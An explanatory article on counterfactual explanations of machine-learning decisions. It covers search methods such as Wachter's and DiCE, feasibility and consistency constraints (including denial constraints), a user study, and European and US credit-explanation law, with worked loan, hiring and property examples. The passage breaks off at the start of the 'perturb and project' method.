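# Domain knowledge and semantic constraints in counterfactual explanations of machine-learning decisions

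## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different in their data for a machine-learning model to reach another decision. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it refused her loan because her annual income was £30,000, and would have granted it if her income had been £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives this example and sets out both the idea and a method for computing such explanations. It proposes them because a model's inner workings are hard to explain. Even the small neural network in the paper's demonstration has 941 adjustable weights, and listing them would not help a customer understand a decision. A counterfactual refers only to the customer's own data. She can use it to understand the decision, to contest it if the data are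 wrong, or to get a better result next time.

A program finds counterfactual explanations by searching for a small change to the data that alters the outcome. The search ignores what the columns mean, so it will lower a person's age or give a doctorate to a sixteen-year-old if that is the smallest change that works. Domain knowledge is what people know about the things the data describes, for instance that nobody gets younger. A semantic constraint is a piece of that knowledge written in a form that a program can enforce.

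### A loan refusal in numbers

A feature is a property with a set of possible values, such as annual salary or level of education. A record is the list of feature values that describes one person or thing to the model. A label is the outcome that the model attaches to the record, here "approve" or "refuse". *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) defines a classifier as a computable function that gives each record a label. The classifier may be a small decision tree or a neural network too complex for people to interpret. Most problems with counterfactuals arise because either kind will usually return a label for any combination of values, even one that no person could have.

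Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a case small enough to work by hand. An applicant earns 75,000 dollars a year and has 25,000 in the bank. The lender's classifier computes

$$\text{score} = \text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} - 225{,}000$$

and approves the loan if the score is zero or more. For this applicant the score is 75,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −25,000, and the label is "refuse".

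A counterfactual is an altered version of a record that the classifier labels differently from the original. Karimi and colleagues point out two for this refusal. Changing the salary to 100,000 or the balance to 30,000, while keeping the other at its original value, gives a score of exactly zero. A salary of 85,000 with a balance of 28,000 also works, as does a salary of ten million, though that would tell the applicant very little. This refusal has infinitely many counterfactuals, so explaining it requires choosing among them.

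### The nearest record with another label

Wachter and colleagues picked the closest. They borrowed the thought from philosophers' work on counterfactual statements, which turns on the "closest possible world" in which something is otherwise. Write $x$ for the original record, $x'$ for an altered one, $f$ for the classifier and $d$ for a measure of distance between records. The basic search problem is then

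$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

To solve it with ordinary machine-learning software, they folded the condition into the quantity to minimise:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

$f$ is the model's numerical output and $y'$ is the output the person wants. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The program finds the best $x'$ for some value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. This is like training a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Because the procedure can get stuck at a local optimum, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

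Everything now hangs on $d$. Two measures dominate, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists versions of both among seven widely used metrics. The simpler measure counts the features that differ:

$$d_0(x, x') = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq x'_j].$$

The other adds up the sizes of the changes, after dividing each by how much that feature varies in the data:

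$$d_1(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}.$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance of the records from the feature's median. Suppose the lender has data on five past applicants with salaries of 40,000, 60,000, 70,000, 90,000 and 130,000. The median is 70,000, the distances from it are 30,000, 10,000, 0, 20,000 and 60,000, and the MAD is therefore 20,000. Suppose also that the MAD for bank balances is 10,000. The three modest counterfactuals then compare as follows.

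| Altered record | Features changed | Scaled size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Salary 100,000, balance 25,000 | 1 | 25,000/20,000 = 1.25 |
| Salary 75,000, balance 30,000 | 1 | 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 |
| Salary 85,000, balance 28,000 | 2 | 10,000/20,000 + 3,000/10,000 = 0.8 |

The count ties the first two rows and ranks the third last. The scaled distance ranks the larger balance first, then the mixed change, then the big pay rise. Both rankings are reasonable, because a short explanation is easier to understand and a small change is often easier to make.

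The scaling matters more when features come in different units. Wachter and colleagues trained their network to predict law students' first-year marks from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, which has a much narrower range than the exam score. One student with a grade average of 3.7 got a counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6. With the MAD-scaled distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed.

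Features without a numerical scale, such as occupation, usually count as 1 if the value differs and 0 if it does not, and their total is added to the scaled distance for the numerical features. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from New York property. A one-bedroom Manhattan condo and a five-bedroom house elsewhere in the city differ in type and neighbourhood, which adds 2 to the distance. Bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area add 4, 5 and 6.04, for a total of 17.04.

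Validity is the requirement that the label flips. A salary of 99,000 is closer to the applicant's record than one of 100,000, but it leaves the score at −1,000, so it does not explain the decision. Every counterfactual is valid by definition, but search programs return candidates, some of which fall short of the threshold, so researchers report validity as a rate. Papers define this rate differently, so their figures are not quite comparable. *FlowCF* (2026) uses the share of cases in which the returned record has the new label, while *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) uses the share in which the search finds any record that changes the prediction.

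### How DiCE searches

Later tests of new methods very often use DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) for comparison. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) include it in *CEL*, their benchmark of 14 widely used methods, alongside the original method of Wachter and colleagues. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced it in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, on the reasoning that any single counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it, and that a handful of different ones is likelier to contain something she can act on. DiCE therefore looks for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ at once, by minimising

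$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

The first term penalises candidates that lack the wanted label $y$. It drops to zero once a candidate is safely past the threshold, since pushing further would only enlarge the change. The second term keeps the candidates near the original record, and the third rewards them for being far apart. For two counterfactuals at distance $\delta$, the determinant equals $1 - 1/(1+\delta)^2$. In the loan example, the higher salary and the higher balance are 1.75 apart on the scaled distance, which gives 0.87. Balances of 30,000 and 31,000 are 0.1 apart, which gives only 0.17, so this term favours the salary and balance pair, which offers a real choice.

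DiCE starts from $k$ random records and adjusts them together by gradient descent for at most 5,000 steps. It then undoes small numerical changes as long as the label holds, which makes the explanations shorter. This version works only if the program can compute the model's gradient. For other models, DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* describes three methods in the software library: random sampling, a genetic algorithm, and a lookup of the nearest training records that have the wanted label. Users can also specify which features to vary and within what range.

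### When the nearest record is impossible

Now suppose the lender adds age to the model, subtracting 12,500 points for each year over 40 and adding 12,500 for each year under. The applicant is exactly 40, so her score is still −25,000. Suppose also that the median absolute deviation of age among past applicants is ten years. If she were 38, her score would be zero and the label would be "approve". The distance is 2/10 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the larger bank balance. The nearest counterfactual is therefore that she would have got the loan had she been two years younger. It is valid and changes only one feature, and no counterfactual is closer by either distance.

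The search is working as designed. Dividing by the median absolute deviation makes a change in a feature count for less if people differ widely in that feature. DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* presents the same quantity as a measure of how hard a feature is to change, but variation between people doesn't show how easily one person can change. Applicants' ages vary widely, for example, yet no applicant can lower her own. The count for non-numerical features also ignores difficulty. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that a new degree is much harder to obtain than most other changes of category, but they still count it as 1, like the rest.

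Real software produces such results. One example in the DiCE documentation starts from a married 50-year-old man with some college education, whom the model classifies as a high earner. One of the counterfactuals classified as a low earner is a 17-year-old of another race, still married and with some college education. Limiting the range of each feature helps little. The documentation notes that 20 is a valid age but that nobody can go from 22 to 20, and it leaves support for such rules to a future release. Returning only real people from the training data does not solve the problem either. In another DiCE example, this method offers a married 26-year-old with a bachelor's degree as the counterfactual for an unmarried 27-year-old with only a school education, who cannot become younger.

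How often counterfactuals break such rules depends on which rules one checks. On four standard datasets, Asael and colleagues found that at least 55.9 per cent of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it matters at least as much for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as a close one, but their distance function could not guarantee that the world was possible.

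The remedy is to change where the search looks. Iakovets and colleagues state the constrained problem most cleanly:

$$\min_{x' \in \Omega(x)} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

The only new element is $\Omega(x)$, the set of feasible records. It depends on $x$ because the records a person can reach depend on her current one. With distance measured as the number of changed features, the search generates every feasible record with one change and runs the classifier on each. It goes on to two changes only if none of these records flips the label.

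Three kinds of rule determine which records are feasible:

- A consistency constraint says which combinations of feature values can exist at all, whatever the starting record; one of Asael and colleagues' examples is that nobody under 17 holds a doctorate.
- An actionability constraint says which changes are possible from a given starting record, so that, in an example from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, a person without a PhD may gain one but a person with a PhD cannot lose it.
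- A consequence rule says which other features change when one feature changes: if people save 30 per cent of their salary, as in the loan example of Karimi and colleagues, a rise from 75,000 to 85,000 also lifts the balance from 25,000 to 28,000, and that is enough for approval.

A record is feasible if it satisfies every rule in force. Feasibility is easy to confuse with plausibility, partly because researchers use "plausible" in different ways. Iakovets and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible when it obeys their rules, whereas Furman and colleagues call it plausible when it lies where the data are dense. The word is best kept for the second, statistical sense. A 38-year-old with 25,000 in the bank is as plausible as any other applicant, but she is not a feasible counterfactual for a 40-year-old, who cannot become younger.

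With the rule that age cannot fall, the search in the loan example again gives a balance of 30,000, and the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Adding rules can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer, because rules only remove candidate records, and they may remove all of them. Recourse is a feasible change by which a person can obtain the decision she wants. If the lender's model refused people purely for being over 39, a 40-year-old would have no recourse. For linear classifiers such as the one in the loan example, Ustun and colleagues show that a solver can prove that a person has no recourse, which a failed search for a counterfactual does not.

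## Why background rules should limit the changes considered, and when they should not

The case for adding rules to the search rests on three premises:

1. An explanation serves a purpose, such as advising someone, helping her understand a decision or helping her contest it.
2. Advice that nobody can follow is useless.
3. A classifier's behaviour on records that cannot occur affects no real decision.

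These premises are true, or nearly so. They imply that a search that skips infeasible records loses nothing and returns explanations people can use, but they do not justify every rule for every purpose.

### Testing the premises

Explanations serve different purposes, which can call for different counterfactuals. For the 40-year-old loan applicant, the nearest counterfactual was to be 38. This is useless as advice because she cannot get younger, but it shows her that the lender considers age, which she may want to challenge. If the lender has her date of birth wrong and she really is 38, it also shows her exactly which entry to correct.

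Advice to make an impossible change is useless, and it can also do harm by taking the place of a possible one. In the loan example, a search that stops at "two years younger" never reaches the larger bank balance. But a rule against impossible changes should exclude only those changes. Bertossi points out that if age may rise but not fall, the search can still find a counterfactual in which the applicant is older, and the lender could then tell her to wait. Fixing age altogether would rule out that advice. An applicant with no feasible change also benefits from knowing it, since she can go to another lender instead of trying to satisfy this one.

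One of Bertossi's examples is a small decision tree for whether to play tennis. On a sunny day with normal humidity and a weak wind, the label is "yes". It changes to "no" if the humidity is high, or if the day is rainy with a strong wind. If rain and strong wind never occur together in some region, that combination never stops a game there, so a player who asks what would have kept her at home should be told only about humidity.

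However, other people do fit the record of a 38-year-old with 25,000 in the bank and may well apply, so the label it gets is a real decision about them. The premise about impossible records therefore supports consistency constraints but not actionability constraints. Actionability constraints rest entirely on the premise about useless advice, so someone who is not looking for advice has no reason to want them.

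Even consistency constraints have exceptions. Impossible records sometimes reach a classifier because clerks mistype and applicants lie. If a clerk enters an age of 16 instead of 61, the lender's records may show a sixteen-year-old with a doctorate. The classifier will still label that record, and the decision will affect a real applicant. An engineer who wants to catch such failures should deliberately include impossible records in the search. So should anyone who doubts the constraint itself, since a rule such as "rain never comes with strong wind" is a claim about a climate and could be wrong.

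### Mary's application

The main objection to constraints is that an impossible change can be informative, as another of Bertossi's examples shows. A removals company uses a program to decide whom to hire. Each applicant's record holds an application code, whether the person can lift heavy things, and the person's gender, weight, height and age. Mary can lift heavy things, weighs 160 pounds, is six feet tall and is 28 years old. The program rejects her, but changing only the gender in her record from F to M makes the program accept her.

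Bertossi uses the case to introduce logical rules about who counts as fit to lift and does not discuss discrimination, but the two records strongly suggest it. Apart from sex, they match on everything the company tracks, including the ability to do the job, yet the program hires only the man.

This counterfactual is useless to Mary as advice. A search that treats gender as unchangeable would discard it. If the nearest remaining counterfactual were a higher weight, the company would tell Mary to gain weight. Gaining weight might work, but the advice would leave out what she most needs to know, which is that the decision depended on her gender.

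This one record shows conclusively that, with everything else equal, gender decided the outcome. Whether that is unlawful is a legal question, and a single record cannot show how many other women the program treats the same way. To count them, an auditor would switch the gender in every woman's record and see how often the label changes.

The auditor learns much less if the label stays the same. If the company deletes the gender column, nobody can switch it, but the program may still reject most women by requiring a certain height and weight. To detect this, the auditor needs a consequence rule, such as an estimate of how tall and heavy Mary would have been as a man. People can reasonably disagree about that estimate, which the plain switch doesn't need.

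Changing only Mary's gender works because the altered record is consistent. Plenty of 28-year-old men are six feet tall and weigh 160 pounds. But if the data also had a column for pregnancy and Mary were pregnant, changing only her gender would produce a pregnant man. The program would give him a label, but no such applicant has ever existed, so the auditor can learn nothing from the label about how the company treats men. The auditor has to change both entries. If the program accepts the man who is not pregnant, the cause could be either gender or pregnancy. The auditor can find out which by testing a third record, for a woman who is not pregnant and otherwise matches Mary. If the program rejects her too, gender matters by itself. If it accepts her, pregnancy made the difference, which is a different complaint but still one that only women will have.

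### Which purpose needs which rules

A discrimination test, then, drops the actionability constraints and keeps the consistency constraints. Advice needs every kind of rule, including consequence rules, which are easy to forget. Without them, the recommended change can be larger than necessary. In the earlier loan example, a search that ignored the applicant's growing savings would recommend an income of 100,000 when 85,000 is enough.

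| Purpose | Consistency constraints | Actionability constraints | Consequence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on getting a different decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding an error in the record | Yes | No | No |
| Testing for discrimination | Yes | No | Only to catch indirect effects |
| Understanding the classifier's real decisions | Yes | No | No |

Errors have their own row because correcting a record doesn't change the person. If a lender has someone's age or education wrong, the correction may lower it, which could not happen in the person's life. The correction also changes nothing else. If the lender corrects a salary that it had entered too low, the applicant's savings stay the same.

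### How a lender could hide a feature

Suppose the loan applicant is 60 instead of 40, with the same salary of 75,000 and 25,000 in the bank. At 12,500 points a year, the 20 extra years lower her score by 250,000, from −25,000 to −275,000. With no rules, the nearest counterfactual is once again that she is 38, a change of 22 years and a scaled distance of 22/10 = 2.2.

Now the lender declares age unchangeable, which is correct. The nearest counterfactual becomes a bank balance of 80,000, at a distance of 5.5, and the lender writes to the 60-year-old that she would have got the loan with that balance. A 40-year-old with identical finances gets a letter that gives the figure as 30,000. Neither letter mentions age. The 60-year-old could find out that she needed an extra 50,000 in savings because of her age only by comparing letters with someone younger.

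Everything in both letters is true, and the change they describe is feasible. This is hard to police because an honest lender would also treat age as unchangeable, so nobody can tell from a single letter whether the lender meant to help the applicant or to conceal something from her. Whoever lists the unchangeable features also decides, intentionally or not, which features applicants never hear about.

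The lender can keep the lock for advice if it also lists every feature that weighed heavily in the decision, including the locked ones, or runs a second search with the lock off and gives the result to the applicant or an auditor. For the 60-year-old, that second search returns her age straight away.

### Do people learn more from realistic counterfactuals?

An experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), reported in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, suggested that odd counterfactuals help people understand a classifier better than realistic ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

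The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to run an imaginary zoo. Each player started with ten aliens and, in each of twelve rounds, chose how many leaves of five plants to feed them, up to six of each. The pack grew or shrank depending on the diet. Under a rule hidden from the players, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet included one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants had no effect.

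After every second round, the players saw what they had fed the aliens and what would have worked better. Half got the closest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to the diet they had chosen that would have improved the result. The other half got plausible counterfactuals, which in this experiment meant diets that appeared in the training data. The researchers had thinned out those data so that the two kinds of feedback would differ.

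They then excluded 26 players for rushing, failing attention checks or answering mechanically, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group's packs grew larger during the game. In the last two rounds, it led the plausible group by 0.69 and then 1.10 standard deviations, both statistically significant. Over all twelve rounds, the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.11), but the difference in how the groups changed over time was (p = 0.017).

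The closest group was no better at explaining the rule. When the researchers asked which plants mattered, its members got an average of 2.85 out of five right, compared with 3.21 in the plausible group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The gap between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.26), but only the plausible group did reliably better than guessing. The two groups rated the feedback about equally helpful.

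This is one small experiment with an artificial task, and it excluded 16 of the 50 players in the plausible group but only 10 of the 50 in the closest group. It also didn't test the effect of ruling out impossible records, because every diet in the zoo is possible and a player could try any of them in the next round. Restricting suggestions to the training data removed only usable diets that happened to be missing from a thinned-out sample, and it gave players suggestions that were further from what they had done. That is a good reason not to insist on plausibility when someone is learning an unfamiliar system, but it doesn't justify showing people impossible records, such as a sixteen-year-old with a doctorate.

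The players also knew nothing about alien diets, so no suggestion could seem strange to them. Kuhl and colleagues give this as a likely reason why plausibility did not help. The result might not carry over to bank customers, who know a good deal about salaries and ages.

More recent studies have mostly collected people's ratings of counterfactuals. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses data from 206 people who rated 30 counterfactual scenarios on eight scales, including feasibility, trust and overall satisfaction. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, each participant rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals on plausibility, understandability, satisfaction and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Such ratings can show which explanations people like, but they are weak evidence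 about learning, because the two groups in the zoo study gave nearly the same ratings but performed differently.

When a counterfactual explanation is meant as advice, people's own judgements matter a great deal. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 people, followed by a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications. It argues for measuring the effort of a change separately for each user, since a user's view of that effort may differ from what the system's designer assumed. A rule can establish that a change is possible for someone, but that person may still find several easy changes more useful than a single hard one.

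### Legal requirements

European law treats such explanations mainly as a means of contesting decisions. In the central case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of this right is to let them express their point of view on the decision and contest it.

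The company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. Giving her a formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty. The Court added that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if the company told her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, which the judgment permits but does not require.

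The Court did not require the variation to be one she could bring about, and such a requirement would fit poorly with the purpose of contesting a decision. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had listed the data the company should disclose, giving date of birth, address and sex as examples. A search limited to things she could readily change would have covered only one of those three, her address. A company also cannot withhold the explanation just by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

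In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can comply without giving a counterfactual.

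The CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, quotes another part of the interpretation, under which a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It also cites courts and Congress on the purposes of the notices, which are to discourage discrimination, help people improve their credit standing and let them correct mistakes. The same notice has to serve all these purposes, even though they call for different rules.

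The agency withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, and the duty to give specific reasons still stands. In April 2026 the agency amended Regulation B itself. According to Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026), the amendments affect lending programmes for particular groups, deadlines for small-business lending and liability for disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but weighs more heavily on a protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the new rule in court. Changing only gender or age cannot detect disparate impact, because the effect is indirect.

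The letter to the 60-year-old would not satisfy the American rules. Her age accounts for 250,000 of the 275,000 points she lacks, so it is a principal reason, and the lender has to name it even if she can do nothing about it. The lender would not necessarily be admitting an offence by doing so, because the Act permits lenders to consider age in certain scoring systems. But a lender that writes its notices from a counterfactual search with age held fixed will always leave age out.

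## Consistency: which combinations of feature values can exist

Almost every use of a counterfactual needs consistency constraints. The simplest come from how computers store categories, not from facts about loans or people.

### One category in several columns

Most classifiers do arithmetic on their inputs, so a feature such as marital status has to become numbers. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which gives each category a column of its own. A married person has a 1 under "married" and a 0 under "single", "divorced" and "widowed". A search that treats these as four separate features can put a 1 in two of them, a 0 in all of them or 0.4 in one, and none of these results describes a marital status. Two conditions on the columns $d_1, \dots, d_k$ rule them all out:

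$$d_j \in \{0, 1\} \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_j d_j = 1.$$

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) builds these conditions into the search. The 2017 method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell often returned values such as −0.7 for a law student's race, in a column that should hold only 0 or 1. They worked around this by searching twice, once with race fixed at each value, and keeping the closer result. This is manageable for one column, but Russell estimates that it would take about four million runs for a home-loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO.

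Some columns in the FICO data mix quantities with codes. In the column for months since the applicant's last late payment, 7 means seven months, −7 can mean that she has never been late, and −9 means that she has no credit record. Russell gives each code its own column, adds another to mark an ordinary number, and requires exactly one of these columns to be 1. An integer-programming solver, which handles linear conditions on whole-number variables, then finds the nearest record that translates back into the original format. For one refused applicant, the counterfactual was a risk estimate of 72 instead of −9. She would learn from this that her application failed only because the estimate was missing.

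A record can pass these checks and still give a sixteen-year-old a doctorate. Excluding that takes a rule that connects different features.

### Denial constraints

A denial constraint lists some conditions and forbids them to hold together. For a single record $t$, it has the form

$$\forall t \; \neg\bigl(P_1(t) \wedge \dots \wedge P_m(t)\bigr),$$

which reads "for every record, it is not the case that $P_1$ to $P_m$ are all true". Each condition compares a feature with a fixed value. The doctorate rule becomes

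$$\forall t \; \neg\bigl(t.\text{age} < 17 \wedge t.\text{education} = \text{Doctorate}\bigr).$$

One-hot encoding can be expressed with rules of the same form. One rule forbids the "married" and "single" columns from both being 1, and similar rules cover the other pairs. Another rule forbids all the columns from being 0, and a last group forbids any value other than 0 or 1.

A denial constraint can also forbid a combination of values across two records:

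$$\forall t_1, t_2 \; \neg\bigl(P_1(t_1, t_2) \wedge \dots \wedge P_m(t_1, t_2)\bigr).$$

Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2005), in *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions*, give the example of a rule that no employee may earn more than her manager. This rule compares two different people, while actionability constraints cover comparisons of the same person before and after a change.

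Some pair rules say that one feature determines another. Adult, a standard census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, records education twice, as the name of a qualification and as a number of years. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis Without Training*, count exactly 16 pairings of name and number in the real data. The rule is

$$\forall t_1, t_2 \; \neg\bigl(t_1.\text{education} = t_2.\text{education} \wedge t_1.\text{years} \neq t_2.\text{years}\bigr),$$

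or in words, no two people have the same qualification but different numbers of years. Someone could instead write 16 one-record rules, one for each qualification. The pair rule does the same job without them, because the correct numbers are already in the data.

A program tests a counterfactual against a pair rule by comparing it with every record in the dataset. A candidate $x'$ is consistent with the dataset $D$ and the set of rules $\Sigma$ if $D \cup \{x'\}$ satisfies $\Sigma$, that is, if adding the candidate to the data breaks no rule. Each record can make some candidates inconsistent, and adding more records cannot make them consistent again, so a single wrong entry may rule out a whole class of real people or things.

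In Asael and colleagues' version of this form, a condition can compare a feature only with a fixed value or with the same feature in another record. It cannot express a rule that compares two features of one record, such as the rule in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading must be at least as high as her lowest. Chomicki and Marcinkowski's more general version can express it. Neither version supports arithmetic, so a rule that a total equals the sum of its parts needs an equation instead.

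### Impossible, improbable, unobserved, unlike the data

Researchers call a counterfactual "unrealistic" or "implausible" when it is impossible, improbable, unobserved, or unlike the data, but only impossibility justifies an absolute ban.

Official statisticians have long distinguished impossible values from improbable ones. They check survey returns against rules called edits, which Scholtus, in *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits*, divides into hard and soft. A hard edit holds by definition. For example, a company's profit equals its turnover minus its costs, so a return in which these figures don't match contains an error. A soft edit flags values that are suspicious but occasionally correct, such as a profit above 60 per cent of turnover. Scholtus notes that automatic checking marks some correct values as errors when it treats soft edits as hard. A counterfactual search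 that treats soft constraints as hard likewise discards records that could exist.

Many rules in this field are soft. Even the doctorate rule is, strictly speaking, since a prodigy could finish a thesis at sixteen. Asael and colleagues also limit the number of bedrooms in a Manhattan home, to nine in one example and four in another, but a rich enough family could exceed either limit.

A combination's absence from the data is even weaker evidence that it cannot exist. Researchers who build artificial populations for traffic models distinguish sampling zeros from structural zeros. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) defines a sampling zero as a combination of features that exists in the population but not in the sample, and a structural zero as one that does not exist in the population.

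A sample can miss many combinations that exist in the population. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) pools South Korean travel surveys of 1,066,319 people, with 13 features for each person. Those features allow about 197 million combinations, of which 264,005 occur in the surveys. A random 5 per cent sample contained only 30,820 of these. About 44 per cent of the people surveyed had a combination that was missing from the sample, so a ban on unobserved combinations would have wrongly ruled out theirs.

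Some researchers still rule out combinations that do not appear in their data. Tang and colleagues score their own method by counting every combination absent from the full surveys as impossible, although the surveys are themselves a sample of the country. *GeCo* (2021), which describes a system for finding counterfactuals, lets an analyst link education with income, and the search then considers only pairs of values that occur together in the data.

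Researchers measure how much a counterfactual differs from the data in several ways. *GradCFA* (2026) averages the distance to the nearest records. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct typical records, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an outlier. *ACE* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours. All three call the result plausibility. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also uses the term, but as a general heading under which it lists domain-consistency and density-consistency separately.

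No such plausibility measure can replace a rule. The Adult dataset records education in two columns, one for the degree and one for its number, and a bachelor's degree is number 13. A record that pairs a bachelor's degree with the number 12 is one small step from thousands of real records, so it looks highly plausible, but its two values contradict each other. A 90-year-old undergraduate, by contrast, is far from most records but possible.

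Programs that generate artificial records make such errors even when their output closely resembles real data. Zhao and colleagues trained three of them on Adult and had each produce 32,561 records. The number of years was wrong in 0.009 per cent of the records (three records) from one program, 0.19 per cent from another and 61.1 per cent from the third. The last two programs scored almost the same, 0.973 and 0.972 out of 1, on a standard measure of how well the relations between columns match the real data.

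Generated records often break other kinds of rules too. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) tested four generators on seven datasets in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*. In every dataset whose columns obeyed equations, at least 98.2 per cent of the generated records broke one, partly because a generator that only imitates the data will almost never produce an exact total. Inequalities are easier to satisfy by chance, but on one dataset 77.8 per cent of records broke at least one.

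Counterfactuals that obey the rules also tend to resemble the training data. In a test by Iakovets and colleagues, their average distance from the five nearest training records was 0.354, compared with 0.944 for counterfactuals from an unconstrained search. However, a good score does not mean that people will find a counterfactual believable. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports generally weak correlations between the standard metrics and people's ratings.

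### A condo that is too big for its bedrooms

Asael and colleagues illustrate their method with a classifier that predicts whether a New York property is worth more than a million dollars. The property in question is a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet, and the prediction is "no". The dataset includes these four properties:

| Property | Type | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Location |
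|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Condo | 2 | 2 | 1,400 | Manhattan |
| B | Condo | 3 | 2 | 704 | Brooklyn |
| C | Condo | 2 | 4 | 1,568 | Staten Island |
| D | House | 5 | 6 | 4,357 | New York |

A program that searches data for regularities produced this rule:

$$\forall t_1, t_2 \; \neg\bigl(t_1.\text{type} = t_2.\text{type} \wedge t_1.\text{beds} > t_2.\text{beds} \wedge t_1.\text{baths} > t_2.\text{baths} \wedge t_1.\text{sqft} < t_2.\text{sqft}\bigr).$$

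In words, if two properties are of the same type and one has more bedrooms and more bathrooms, it cannot have less floor space.

DiCE's counterfactual enlarges the condo to 1,750 square feet, which changes the prediction to "yes". The enlarged condo conflicts with A, B and C, since each has more bedrooms and more bathrooms but less space. D is a house, so the rule does not compare it with a condo. Under the rule, a condo with one bedroom and one bathroom can be no larger than the smallest condo that has more of both, which is B at 704 square feet. The method therefore shrinks the counterfactual to 704 square feet, and the prediction goes back to "no".

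This ceiling comes from B alone, a three-bedroom condo barely larger than the original one-bedroom. B might be a cramped flat or a typing error. Either way, it makes the program treat every one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo above 704 square feet as unrealistic, including an ordinary one of 750. Without B, the properties in the table would set the ceiling at 1,400. More rooms usually mean more space, but the program enforces this soft rule as a hard one.

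The method then tries again from the 704-square-foot version and finds a condo with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, for which the prediction is "yes". The extra bathrooms help because A and B have only two, so the rule no longer compares the condo with them. Of the properties in the table, only C still has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than the condo, so C's 1,568 square feet is the new limit. Most buyers would find three bathrooms for one bedroom stranger than a spacious one-bedroom flat. The consistent proposal is also further from the original, at a distance of 3.46 compared with 1.76 for DiCE's proposal, when floor space is scaled by 608.5 square feet as in the paper.

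The rules also allow odd properties, such as another of DiCE's proposals, which had four bedrooms, one bathroom and 2,365 square feet.

### Perturb and project

The method alternates between changing a record to alter its label and moving the result to the nearest consistent record:

1. Put the original record in a queue.
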